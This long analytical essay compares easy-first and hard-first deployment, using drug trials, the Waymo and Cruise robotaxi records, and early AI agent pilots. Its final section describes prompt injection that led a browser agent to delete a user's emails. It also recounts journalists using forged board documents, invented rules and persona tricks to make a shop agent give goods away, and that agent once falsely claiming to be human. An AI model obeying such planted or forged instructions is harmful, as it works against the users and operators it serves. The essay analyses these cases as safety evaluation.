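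Researchers can also make a trial easier by choosing cooperative participants. Before the Physicians' Health Study began, researchers spent 18 weeks giving placebo pills to the doctors who had volunteered, then excluded the third or so who admitted to not taking them properly. The rest took their pills about 90% of the time over five years, which made any effect easier to detect. A pilot that uses a shop's own employees as customers has a similar advantage, but employees are more likely than the public to give clear instructions and forgive mistakes. The FDA cautions that some kinds of selection leave researchers with too little information about older patients and those with several illnesses.

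### A misleading early sign

People who have recently had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats. Those with more than ten an hour are about four times as likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. Earlier trials of such drugs had failed to show this, and critics thought the reason was that the drugs hadn't suppressed enough beats.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was meant to answer that criticism. The researchers gave patients encainide or flecainide and kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 70%. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate. The extra beats had been a warning sign, but suppressing them did not remove the danger. The FDA thinks the drugs themselves probably caused fatal heart rhythms.

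CAST shows that selecting the most promising cases can't make up for measuring the wrong thing. A shop could make a similar mistake with a refund agent if it judged the agent by the number of complaints. An agent that approved almost every dispute would receive very few complaints while giving away a lot of money. If the shop chose the product lines with the fewest complaints for the agent's first unsupervised work, it might choose the ones where the agent was losing the most money.

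The screening phase of CAST had another weakness. Some patients died during it, but every patient was taking a drug and had recently had a heart attack, so nobody could tell whether the drugs were responsible. A follow-up trial, CAST-II, gave some patients a placebo during screening. Nineteen patients on the drug, ethmosin, died, compared with one on placebo, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Without the placebo group, they might have attributed those deaths to heart disease and gone on to test the drug on the survivors.

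Screening can also hide harm by removing the people who suffer it. In two large trials of carvedilol for heart failure, researchers excluded patients who could not tolerate the drug during an initial test period, and some of those patients died. The trials correctly showed that the drug helped the patients who remained, but they made it look easier to tolerate than it would be for someone starting treatment. A shop would make the same mistake if its record of the agent's performance left out customers who gave up and asked for an employee.

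### Changing a trial as results come in

Researchers often don't know beforehand which patients will respond to a drug. An adaptive design lets them change later steps of a trial as results come in, following rules set before it starts. I-SPY 2, a trial for women with newly diagnosed breast cancer that has spread locally, tests several new drugs, each added to standard chemotherapy before surgery. Doctors first measure biological markers in each patient's tumour to see which drugs might suit her. The trial compares how often each treatment leaves no cancer at surgery, and these results influence which drugs later patients with similar tumours receive. The most promising drugs go on to larger trials.

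This is adaptive enrichment, since the results help determine which patients receive which drug. In a simpler version, a trial enrols both likely and unlikely responders, and stops enrolling the unlikely ones if an early analysis shows that they benefit much less. This is the reverse of the staged schemes for agents, which start narrow and become wider. A shop could copy the trial by having its agent handle a few refunds of every low-stakes kind and then withdrawing it from the kinds it handles badly.

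Researchers have to plan such changes in advance because a flexible trial gives them more chances to be wrong. The *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) from ICH, an international body that coordinates drug regulation, emphasises controlling the Type I error rate, the chance of concluding that a useless drug works. Trials commonly limit it to 5%. But if researchers check a useless drug's results against the 5% threshold five times at equal intervals, and stop as soon as the drug appears to work, their chance of a false success is about 14%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, they have to set a stricter threshold for each check, just as the shop had to when it allowed its agent two attempts at a gate.

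A second problem is that choosing the best result exaggerates it. Suppose that a shop tries four versions of its agent on 100 disputes each, and that every version has a true failure rate of 20%. By luck alone, the best of the four will appear to fail on about 16%. If the shop adopts that version, its failure rate will seem to rise later, even though the agent hasn't changed. The shop can avoid being misled by using new disputes to estimate the chosen version's failure rate.

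ICH also recommends that only an independent committee see the results for each treatment while a trial is running. Doctors who know that a drug is doing badly may enrol different patients or treat them differently, and patients may drop out. Employees who hear that an agent is about to pass its gate might likewise start checking it less carefully or send it fewer difficult disputes.

Adaptive designs don't suit every trial. They help little if patients enrol much faster than results arrive, because most patients will have been treated before anyone can change the plan. An agent that can handle thousands of refunds before the first complaint arrives has the same problem, unless the shop slows it down. Trials that stop early because a drug works also provide less information about its safety.

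The E20 guideline was released as a draft in June 2025. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, February 2026) reported that drug companies praised it overall but objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than fixed ones. E20 was apparently still a draft in June 2026, since the finalized guideline listed in *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, Swissmedic's account of ICH's meeting that month, concerns good clinical practice.

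The FDA has also issued draft guidance on first-in-human studies of drugs for solid tumours (RAPS, *FDA issues draft guidance on early-phase IND studies for solid tumors*) and added a section on basket trials to a 2023 draft guidance (RAPS, *FDA revises master protocol guidance with new section on basket trials*). A basket trial tests a drug in several diseases or types of disease at once, much as a developer might try an agent in several small settings instead of choosing one.

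### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Very ill patients may accept a risky drug because they have the most to gain from it. The patients in Chow and colleagues' trial had thyroid cancer that was becoming resistant to the standard treatment, and they signed consent forms. Healthy volunteers usually get no medical benefit, but they can also refuse. People affected by an agent may get no benefit and have no chance to refuse, like the other road users in San Francisco or a customer whose account a thief has taken over.

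The medical argument for starting with hard cases is therefore strongest where the people at risk are the ones who would benefit, and where they can refuse. Disputed refunds might meet both conditions if customers could choose between the agent and an employee. The argument is much weaker where most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

Another difference is that developers keep updating an agent, while a drug stays the same during a trial. If a drug harms patients, researchers can change the dose, choose different patients or abandon it, but they can't repair the molecule. An agent's developers can often fix the fault, and fixing it early may protect many later users. Early failures are therefore more valuable for agents than for drugs, which favours hard-first release. But updates also make evidence about an agent go out of date sooner than evidence about a drug such as enalapril, whose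 1987 results still apply. A refund agent's record from last month may describe a version that no longer exists.

Most of the drug trials described here also had control groups, which first deployments of agents often lack. In one trial, researchers took arthritis patients whom the painkiller celecoxib had apparently not helped, and gave some of them a similar drug, rofecoxib, and others celecoxib again. Both groups soon reported much less pain, with no difference between them. If everyone had received rofecoxib, the researchers would have wrongly concluded that it worked where celecoxib had failed. A shop that repairs its agent after an unusually bad week can make the same error, because the next week will probably be better even if the repair did nothing.

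The shop could create a control group by randomly assigning small disputes to the agent or to employees. Someone who doesn't know who handled each case would then judge the outcome. By the formula above, each group would need about 1,200 disputes for a 90% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 15%, which would take less than four weeks at 50 disputes a day per group. The comparison would also show how much harm the agent adds. If employees get 18% of such disputes wrong, an agent that fails on 20% causes only two extra failures per 100, so starting it on hard cases harms customers much less than its failure rate suggests.

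## What the choice of robotaxi cities shows

Waymo opened its driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix, while Cruise started in San Francisco, where driving is harder. Cruise has since closed, and Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week. That outcome favours starting in an easier place, but much less strongly than it seems to, partly because the companies were not assigned to cities at random.

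### Where each company started

Waymo looked for a moderately difficult city rather than the easiest one. Its staff spent weeks in 2016 considering and visiting candidates before choosing Phoenix, which had "the perfect sweet spot of difficulty", according to Tech Brew's *Why some robotaxi companies are looking for their Goldilocks cities*. The area had no snow or ice, new roads, few pedestrians and a friendly regulator, but it also had 45 mph boulevards and left turns across three lanes of oncoming traffic. Chris Ludwick, who worked on the choice, said this let Waymo work on some of the hardest problems without having to "solve everything in order to get to a commercial service".

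Waymo started with an easy environment for its driverless launches but not for its testing. It began giving rides to selected members of the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2017 and opened driverless rides to everyone there in October 2020. In San Francisco, Waymo says it tested with specialists at the wheel for about a decade, including 2.7 million autonomous miles in 2021, before removing them in 2022. Its first driverless passengers in the city were its own employees, according to Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay*. Driverless rides in Los Angeles followed in 2023.

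Cruise got a permit to test in California with safety drivers in 2015. In 2020 it became the first company allowed to test driverless cars in parts of San Francisco, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025). Waymo removed its own drivers there about two years later, so starting in a hard environment did get Cruise into San Francisco sooner. Nearly all of Cruise's first million driverless miles were in the city.

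Even within San Francisco, Cruise began with one of the easier settings. Its early passenger service ran late at night and at no more than 30 mph. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reports that the company's cars in San Francisco met 65% fewer pedestrians and 85% fewer cyclists late at night. At that rate, a fault that appears only near pedestrians would take about three times as many miles to show up.

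Phoenix was easier in most respects, but crash reports suggest that its faster roads made crashes there more serious. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 involving self-driving cars, some of which had safety drivers. They judged that 18% of the crashes on roads with limits of 25 mph or less were possibly serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. The share was 29% where the limit was 30 to 45 mph, and 44% on faster roads. It was 33% in Phoenix and 19% in San Francisco, though different companies and vehicles may explain part of that gap.

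The companies' first million driverless miles don't show which start was safer. Waymo reached a million in January 2023, across several cities, and reported no injuries. By the 3/*n* rule, its true injury rate could have been as high as 3 per million miles. Cruise had one injury, which puts its limit at 4.7 per million miles. The difference between no injuries and one could easily have been luck.

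### Blocked fire engines

Deployment in San Francisco quickly showed that robotaxis could interfere with emergency vehicles and crews. The city's fire department had logged 55 such incidents by August 2023, Mission Local reported. Department memos analysed by Understanding AI describe cars that blocked narrow roads, forcing fire engines to take detours, and cars that parked in front of fire stations. A couple of Cruise cars drove over hoses.

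Many of these problems came from a rule that works well on ordinary streets. A Waymo or Cruise car that couldn't interpret its situation would stop and wait for instructions from headquarters. Usually this only annoyed other drivers, but at a fire or a crash it could delay an ambulance. In August 2023, a Cruise car stood still for more than six minutes at the scene where a city bus had struck a pedestrian. The pedestrian died, but the fire chief did not attribute the death to Cruise, and Understanding AI called it unlikely that the car had made a difference.

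A suburb probably would not have revealed the problem as soon, since Cruise's cars met emergency vehicles 46 times as often in San Francisco as in the Phoenix suburbs. Waymo had offered driverless rides to the public near Phoenix since 2020, yet its trouble with firefighters became a public issue in San Francisco. Of the evidence from robotaxis, this best supports Vogt's argument. But part of the difference may be that incidents in San Francisco were more likely to become known, because firefighters there wrote them down and a Forbes journalist obtained their memos through an open-records request.

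Waymo's years in Phoenix also helped it respond to requests from San Francisco's fire department. The department wanted to be able to take manual control of a stalled car, talk to remote staff without leaning through a window, and warn companies to keep their cars away from an emergency. Waymo's cars already allowed manual control, and the company had a warning system in Phoenix and was working on a similar one for San Francisco. When Understanding AI asked Cruise about the requests, Cruise's representative mentioned no plans for a warning system. Easy-first supporters expect an organisation to develop this kind of procedure while failures are still rare.

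Cruise, meanwhile, was planning to grow. In July 2023, when the company had about 300 cars in San Francisco, Vogt told investors that a city had room for several thousand. The next month, California's motor vehicle department limited Cruise to 50 cars by day and 150 at night. Several people in the industry told Understanding AI that the limit helped Cruise, because the company could keep learning from its mistakes while making fewer of them. The order reduced the number of tasks a day in the harm formula without moving the agent to an easier setting.

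### The crash that ended Cruise's service

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened from two investigations that Cruise later released. The engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators. Their reports describe two separate failures, and only the technical one is related to how hard it is to drive in San Francisco.

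The driving fault came after the car first stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the car classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman pinned beneath it. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of it had hit her and got its own position wrong. As a result, it kept going when it should have made an emergency stop.

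In an easier city, this fault might have gone unnoticed for longer, because it can do this kind of harm only after the car hits a person. But Cruise could have found it on a closed track by putting a dummy under a car and checking whether the car stayed still. Developers should test for rare, severe failures like this one before deploying in any city.

The second failure began the next morning. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission. Cruise's representatives decided to play a video of the crash without explaining it. They did not mention the dragging, and in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with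 correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision.

Cruise's written reports were incomplete too. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, an agreement between Cruise and the federal road safety regulator, states that Cruise sent the regulator the full video on 3 October. But Cruise's required reports of 3 and 11 October left out what the car did after stopping. The first report to describe the dragging came on 3 November. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

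SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Quinn Emanuel found no intentional deceit. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, however, and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but no regulators. It could not determine which video the motor vehicle department had seen. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, adds that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise's omissions are well documented, but most of the evidence about motives comes from the company's side.

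California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said the motor vehicle department's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging. State regulators also said the cars were a danger to the public, according to ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024). Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

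Cruise chose Phoenix, Houston and Dallas when it resumed testing in 2024, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work that December.

The choice of San Francisco explains only part of this outcome. Regulators in Phoenix would also have lost trust in a company that left a dragging out of its reports. But a company in a hard city has more incidents to explain, and more officials are already worried when a serious one happens. Regulators had halved the number of cars Cruise could operate two months before the crash. They might have given the company more time if the same crash had followed three quiet years, though this is impossible to know.

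### A death in an easy city

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, an easier place to drive than San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues cite that crash and Cruise's as enough to reduce public confidence in self-driving cars.

The crash happened during supervised testing, before Uber had reached first deployment. The city was relatively easy and a human was in the car, as most cautious guidance would recommend, but neither measure prevented the death. Wide, fast roads are usually easy to drive on, but their higher speeds make crashes more severe.

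As part of its successful launch, Waymo later carried passengers in driverless cars in Tempe, the suburb where another company had a fatal crash. The streets were largely the same, so the companies' cars and working practices must explain much of the difference in outcome.

### Waymo's crash record by city

On its safety page, Waymo compares its rate of crashes involving any reported injury, across all its driverless miles through June 2026, to an estimated rate for human drivers on similar streets.

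| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

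By these figures, human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's cars have only 1.2 times as many. Waymo's rate is highest in Los Angeles, although that is one of the safer cities for human drivers. A setting that is much harder for humans may be only slightly harder for an agent. But these are averages over several years, and Waymo's gap between San Francisco and Phoenix may have been wider when it first arrived.

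For earlier years, Teoh and colleagues counted Waymo's driverless crashes that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police. In 2023 there were 2.44 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.53 in Phoenix. In 2024 there were 1.41 and 0.96. By this rough measure, San Francisco was about 1.5 times as hard for Waymo in both years, which is much less than the 46-fold difference in encounters with emergency vehicles. Waymo would have needed about two-thirds as many miles in San Francisco as in Phoenix to see the same number of these crashes.

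Waymo's engineers would have learned little from most of those crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles and judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main cause of ten. Crashes like those ten happened about once every five million miles, which is too rare for them to be a developer's main source of lessons in either city. Near misses, calls for remote help and complaints from firefighters are far more common, but companies publish little about them.

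Waymo's crash rate fell by 42% in San Francisco and 37% in Phoenix between 2023 and 2024. Similar falls in two different cities suggest that improvements to the shared software helped more than experience of local streets did. The evidence is weak, because the 2023 rate for San Francisco is based on about six crashes.

Waymo reports its biggest safety advantage over human drivers in San Francisco, but Teoh and colleagues found a bigger one in Phoenix. In their analysis, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 3% above it in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes. Even for injury crashes alone, their estimate of the human rate in San Francisco was 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's.

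Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Waymo multiplies the human crash rate in police data by about 1.5, because people don't report 32% of injury crashes. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used unadjusted police reports from whole urban areas. Overall, Waymo's cars had an injury crash rate 82% lower than human drivers' by the first method, and a police-reportable crash rate 68% lower by the second. But we can't tell from these methods whether Waymo has done better in the easy city or the hard one.

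Other features of the data also make the comparison with human drivers less certain. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT research scientist Bryan Reimer says firm conclusions are difficult because Waymo constantly changes its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by older versions.

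The fleet has now driven almost the 275 million miles that RAND calculated were needed to assess death rates. But RAND assumed no deaths, and Waymo's safety page combines deaths with serious injuries. The combined rate is 95% below Waymo's human benchmark, which is strong evidence about severe crashes overall but doesn't set a separate upper limit on the rate of fatal ones.

### Faults that Waymo found later

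Waymo had low crash rates but had not found all of its software's faults. Parks's *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists the six recalls the company had issued by mid-2026. A robotaxi recall usually means updating the software across the fleet. The earlier recalls concerned towed vehicles and low-speed collisions with gates, chains and utility poles. One in December 2025 concerned stopped school buses, and one in May 2026 came after cars drove into flooded roads.

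A harder first city might not have exposed these faults sooner. Every city has gates and poles. School buses stop on quiet suburban streets at least as often as in crowded city centres, so a developer testing how its cars handle them would do better to drive near schools when the buses are running than to choose a harder city. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries and prompting a federal investigation. School zones, too, are found in easy cities as well as hard ones.

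Flooding depends on rain and drainage. Waymo chose Phoenix partly for its weather, which may have delayed the discovery of that fault. But San Francisco can get heavy rain, and Waymo's cars had operated there without drivers for about four years before the recall. This suggests that the city's difficulty wasn't enough to reveal the fault, unless a recent software update had introduced it.

Freeways are a better test of the two orders, because Waymo opened them to passengers only in November 2025, five years after its public launch in Phoenix. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes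 where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

The problem had therefore appeared in the easier city five weeks before it appeared in the harder one. But the changes Waymo made after the Phoenix incidents did not prevent the Bay Area incidents, where the cars had to interpret a row of cones instead of a sign. Waymo found that its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It recalled 3,871 cars for a software update that made them better at recognising construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help.

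Waymo began bringing back freeway rides on 29 July, first in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere it offered them, which was five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The company says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

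Starting in San Francisco would probably not have prevented this. General Motors had found that construction blocked the lane 19 times as often there as in the Phoenix suburbs. Waymo's driverless cars had dealt with such construction on city streets since 2022, but that experience did not prepare them well enough for closures at freeway speed. Cruise's cars started at no more than 30 mph, which would have given them even less relevant experience. A refund agent could have the same problem if a year of handling small disputes did not prepare it for large bank transfers.

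Waymo had also driven autonomously on freeways for years before it offered rides on them. That testing either missed the fault or led to an inadequate repair. People watching the cars may have taken over before a mistake could develop, or the test routes may have included few closures.

Waymo left freeways until last, although in one sense they are easy to drive. Traffic moves in one direction, there are hardly any pedestrians, and a car can go a long way without making a difficult decision. But the speed makes a mistake more dangerous, especially near road workers. A strict easy-first order might have put freeways early, so Waymo's choice fits the stakes-based view better, even though Phoenix is usually cited as an example of easy-first release.

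The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, whereas one confused human driver doesn't make the next more likely to be confused. Waymo's safety committee first met about the problem on 20 April, nine days after the first incident and one day after five more. In easy and hard cities alike, keeping the whole fleet off a stretch of freeway as soon as one car had wrongly entered it might have prevented most of the entries.

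California's latest order cites only incidents in the Bay Area, but a state regulator has no authority over Arizona, so the updated cars may also have had trouble in Phoenix. The attempt to pass the highway patrol shows that the cars could still mishandle emergency vehicles more than three years after complaints from San Francisco's firefighters. A developer that finds a type of failure early may still not fix it in every setting.

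### How much two companies can prove

Waymo and Cruise provide only one comparison between an easy-first and a hard-first company. If the first city made no difference, the easy-first company would still do better half the time. Even with five such comparisons, chance alone would favor the easy-first company in all five about 3% of the time. Uber's fatal crash happened during supervised testing, so it doesn't add another comparison, but it shows that a company can also fail badly in an easy city.

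Waymo also had more experience than Cruise before launching. It had been driving prototypes since 2009 and had spent a decade on San Francisco's streets when it removed its drivers there. Cruise had spent about five years there when it got its first driverless permit. Cruise might have had the same technical faults and difficulty talking to regulators if it had spent those years in Phoenix, and Waymo might still have succeeded if it had opened in San Francisco in 2020, though perhaps with more complaints from firefighters.

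Difficulty is only one of the reasons companies choose a city. Phoenix offered Waymo light regulation and a growing population. Philipp Kampshoff, a McKinsey consultant, told Tech Brew that a place like downtown Manhattan is probably the hardest in the United States for a robotaxi, but also one of the most profitable. A company under pressure to earn money might choose a hard city and also expand too fast. If it failed because of the fast expansion, the failure would still look like a result of the hard city.

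Cruise had stopped following a strict hard-first order before its crash. Mission Local reported that in September 2023 Vogt said Cruise was operating in 15 cities and called Austin its "tip of the spear" because Texas had simpler rules than California. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, also mixed the two approaches. It launched its service in Las Vegas, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, after receiving a permit in 2024 for driverless tests in San Francisco.

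The most useful comparison would be between Waymo and Cruise on the same San Francisco streets in the same months, but nobody outside the companies can make it properly because Cruise did not publish enough mileage data. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police, 32 of them in San Francisco, but could not calculate crash rates. They judged that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main cause of 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. Those percentages represent nine Cruise crashes and ten Waymo crashes, so the difference could be chance.

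Survivorship bias also distorts the evidence. Waymo can publish 271 million miles of results because it is still operating, and those results include years of repairs. Companies that gave up before launching left almost no driverless record, whether they had planned to start in an easy city or a hard one. Studying only the remaining companies can show which starting places are compatible with success, but not how often each one leads to it.

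SFCTA has proposed rules that would produce better evidence. A company would move through five stages within a city, each with fewer restrictions on fleet size, hours, area, speed, road type and weather. To advance, it would have to meet standards for crashes, unplanned stops and obstruction of emergency crews over a set number of miles. The authority tested the scheme on invented data because companies publish too little to test it on a real operator's record.

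Comparing Waymo's launches in different cities could answer the question better than comparing Waymo with Cruise. Waymo planned to operate in more than 20 cities in 2026, with broadly the same software and management in each. If it published its crashes, stoppages and calls for remote help over the first million miles in each new city, along with the software version, researchers could compare launches in easy and hard cities without differences between companies affecting the results.

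## What the first releases of AI agents show

Developers can change a software agent's environment far more easily than a robotaxi company can change cities. They can block certain websites, cap spending or admit only a few users, and lift each limit later. Anthropic released a browser agent this way. It also had an agent run small shops, first in its own offices and then in a newsroom where people tried to cheat the agent. Other agents have deleted live databases or acted against real people during tests. Most accounts come from the organisations that ran the agents, so they cover only failures those organisations noticed and chose to publish.

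### A browser agent with 1,000 users

In August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot in which 1,000 subscribers could let its AI model, Claude, click buttons and fill in forms in their Chrome browser. According to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company wanted real users because internal tests could not reproduce the full variety of requests people make, websites they visit and attacks they encounter.

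Anthropic's main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them. In one test, Claude read an email containing a fake request from the user's employer to clean up the mailbox, and deleted the user's emails without checking first. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added safeguards and 11.2% afterwards.

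Anthropic blocked Claude from sites offering financial services, adult content or pirated content. Users chose which other sites Claude could open, and Claude had to ask before it published anything, bought anything or shared personal data. The company looked for testers whose systems weren't safety-critical or sensitive, and advised them to begin with sites they trusted. These limits reduced both difficulty and stakes. Trusted sites contain fewer attacks, so the agent fails less often, and blocking banks' websites prevents it from emptying accounts there.

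Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". He added that it came from tests of an autonomous mode that Anthropic did not recommend, and that the default settings involved users much more. The figure also covers only tasks in which someone attacks the agent. If that happened in one task in 1,000, an attack would succeed in about one task in 9,000. If each user gave the agent ten tasks a day, there would be about one successful attack a day with 1,000 users and more than 1,000 a day with a million users. A small pilot was a sensible precaution at that failure rate.

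The extension became available to all paying subscribers in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two main safeguards besides the model's own training. One scans web content for hidden instructions before Claude acts on it, and the other blocks actions that don't match the user's request. Because of the second safeguard, Claude no longer needs a person's approval for every action. Anthropic reduced human supervision as it added users, which will make it harder to tell which change is responsible if failures increase.

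Anthropic's tests show how a clean record can depend on easy cases. On the test it developed for the pilot, no attack succeeded against its newer model Claude Opus 5, even without the two extra safeguards. If that test still had 123 cases and Anthropic ran each one once, the 3/*n* rule would exclude only success rates above 2.4%, and only for attacks of that kind. Anthropic replaced the test with stronger attacks written by professional testers. Of those that reached Opus 5, 3.8% succeeded without the extra safeguards.

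Anthropic ran old and new versions on the stronger test, so it also gives a fair measure of progress. Attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. With the current safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in scenarios where little harm was possible.

The pilot's contribution to this improvement is less clear. Anthropic trains its models on a growing library of attacks collected from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. Its two announcements don't give the share of attacks from each source, the number that pilot users encountered, or how long it took to notice them. Most of the progress might have come from tests that didn't need real users.

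### One shop in two settings

Anthropic's shop is the closest thing to an experiment on moving a similar agent from an easier setting to a harder one. The company opened it with Andon Labs in the lunchroom of its San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked with customers on Slack. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People stacked the shelves.

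At first the shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic then gave it newer models and better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure requiring Claudius to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them to a customer.

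Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to stop Claudius from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the new agent. That agent ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so a developer who adds a second agent to check the first should not count it as an independent safeguard.

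By the end of 2025, Claudius had shops in San Francisco, New York and London and rarely lost money in a given week. Part of this improvement was unrelated to its ability. Employees had grown tired of pressing it for discounts, which made the setting easier.

Some employees tried other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Employees noticed and corrected both mistakes. An ordinary shop might have no customer who knows the law on onion contracts and would bother to mention it.

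Employees found fewer faults as they lost interest, so Anthropic took the shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where the company didn't control the customers. The newspaper's account, republished by To Vima, covers three weeks from mid-November 2025. The reporters tried the older version of Claudius for the first week, then the newer one with its chief executive.

The older version of Claudius followed its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then the newspaper let nearly 70 journalists talk to it. One sent more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius eventually announced that everything was free for a day. Another cited an invented company rule and got Claudius to set all prices to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, and the business went more than $1,000 into debt.

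The newer version refused discounts for a while. Then the journalist who had sent the 140 messages produced a forged company document and fake board minutes. According to these documents, the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the documents, and the goods were free again.

| | Anthropic's offices | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Many months | Three weeks |
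| Customers | Employees, who tried fewer tricks as time passed | Nearly 70 journalists, several of them determined to trick it |
| Versions | Older, then newer | Older for a week, then newer |
| Main failures | Goods sold at a loss, unwise discounts, an illegal contract nearly signed | Everything made free three times, expensive goods given away |
| Money | Losses at first, then mostly profitable weeks | More than $1,000 in debt |

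The newer version succeeded in the offices but not in the newsroom. The customers' hostility was only one difference between the two trials. The journalists sent many messages in a short time, and Anthropic and Andon Labs think the agent may have lost track of its goals as its working memory filled up. Anthropic's employees had also spent months finding faults that the company could fix, whereas the newsroom trial lasted three weeks.

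The older version's first week in the newsroom is a narrower comparison, because the model and the place stayed the same while the number of customers grew. More customers mean more attempts to trick the agent. If each message had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of 140 messages succeeded. But a persistent customer can build on earlier messages, so the chance may rise as the conversation goes on. A pilot with a few polite users would reveal little about this risk.

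This newsroom shop was the earlier example of a hard setting with low stakes. It lost somewhat more than $1,000, some of which the newspaper recovered by returning the PlayStation, and the people who caused the failures were happy to describe them. Anthropic learned that forged documents could override its safeguards, which also matters for other agents, such as a refund agent that receives a forged letter from a courier. But an Anthropic manager told the newspaper that the model had fewer guardrails than the models the company offers its users, so some of the newsroom's tricks might not work on a commercial product.

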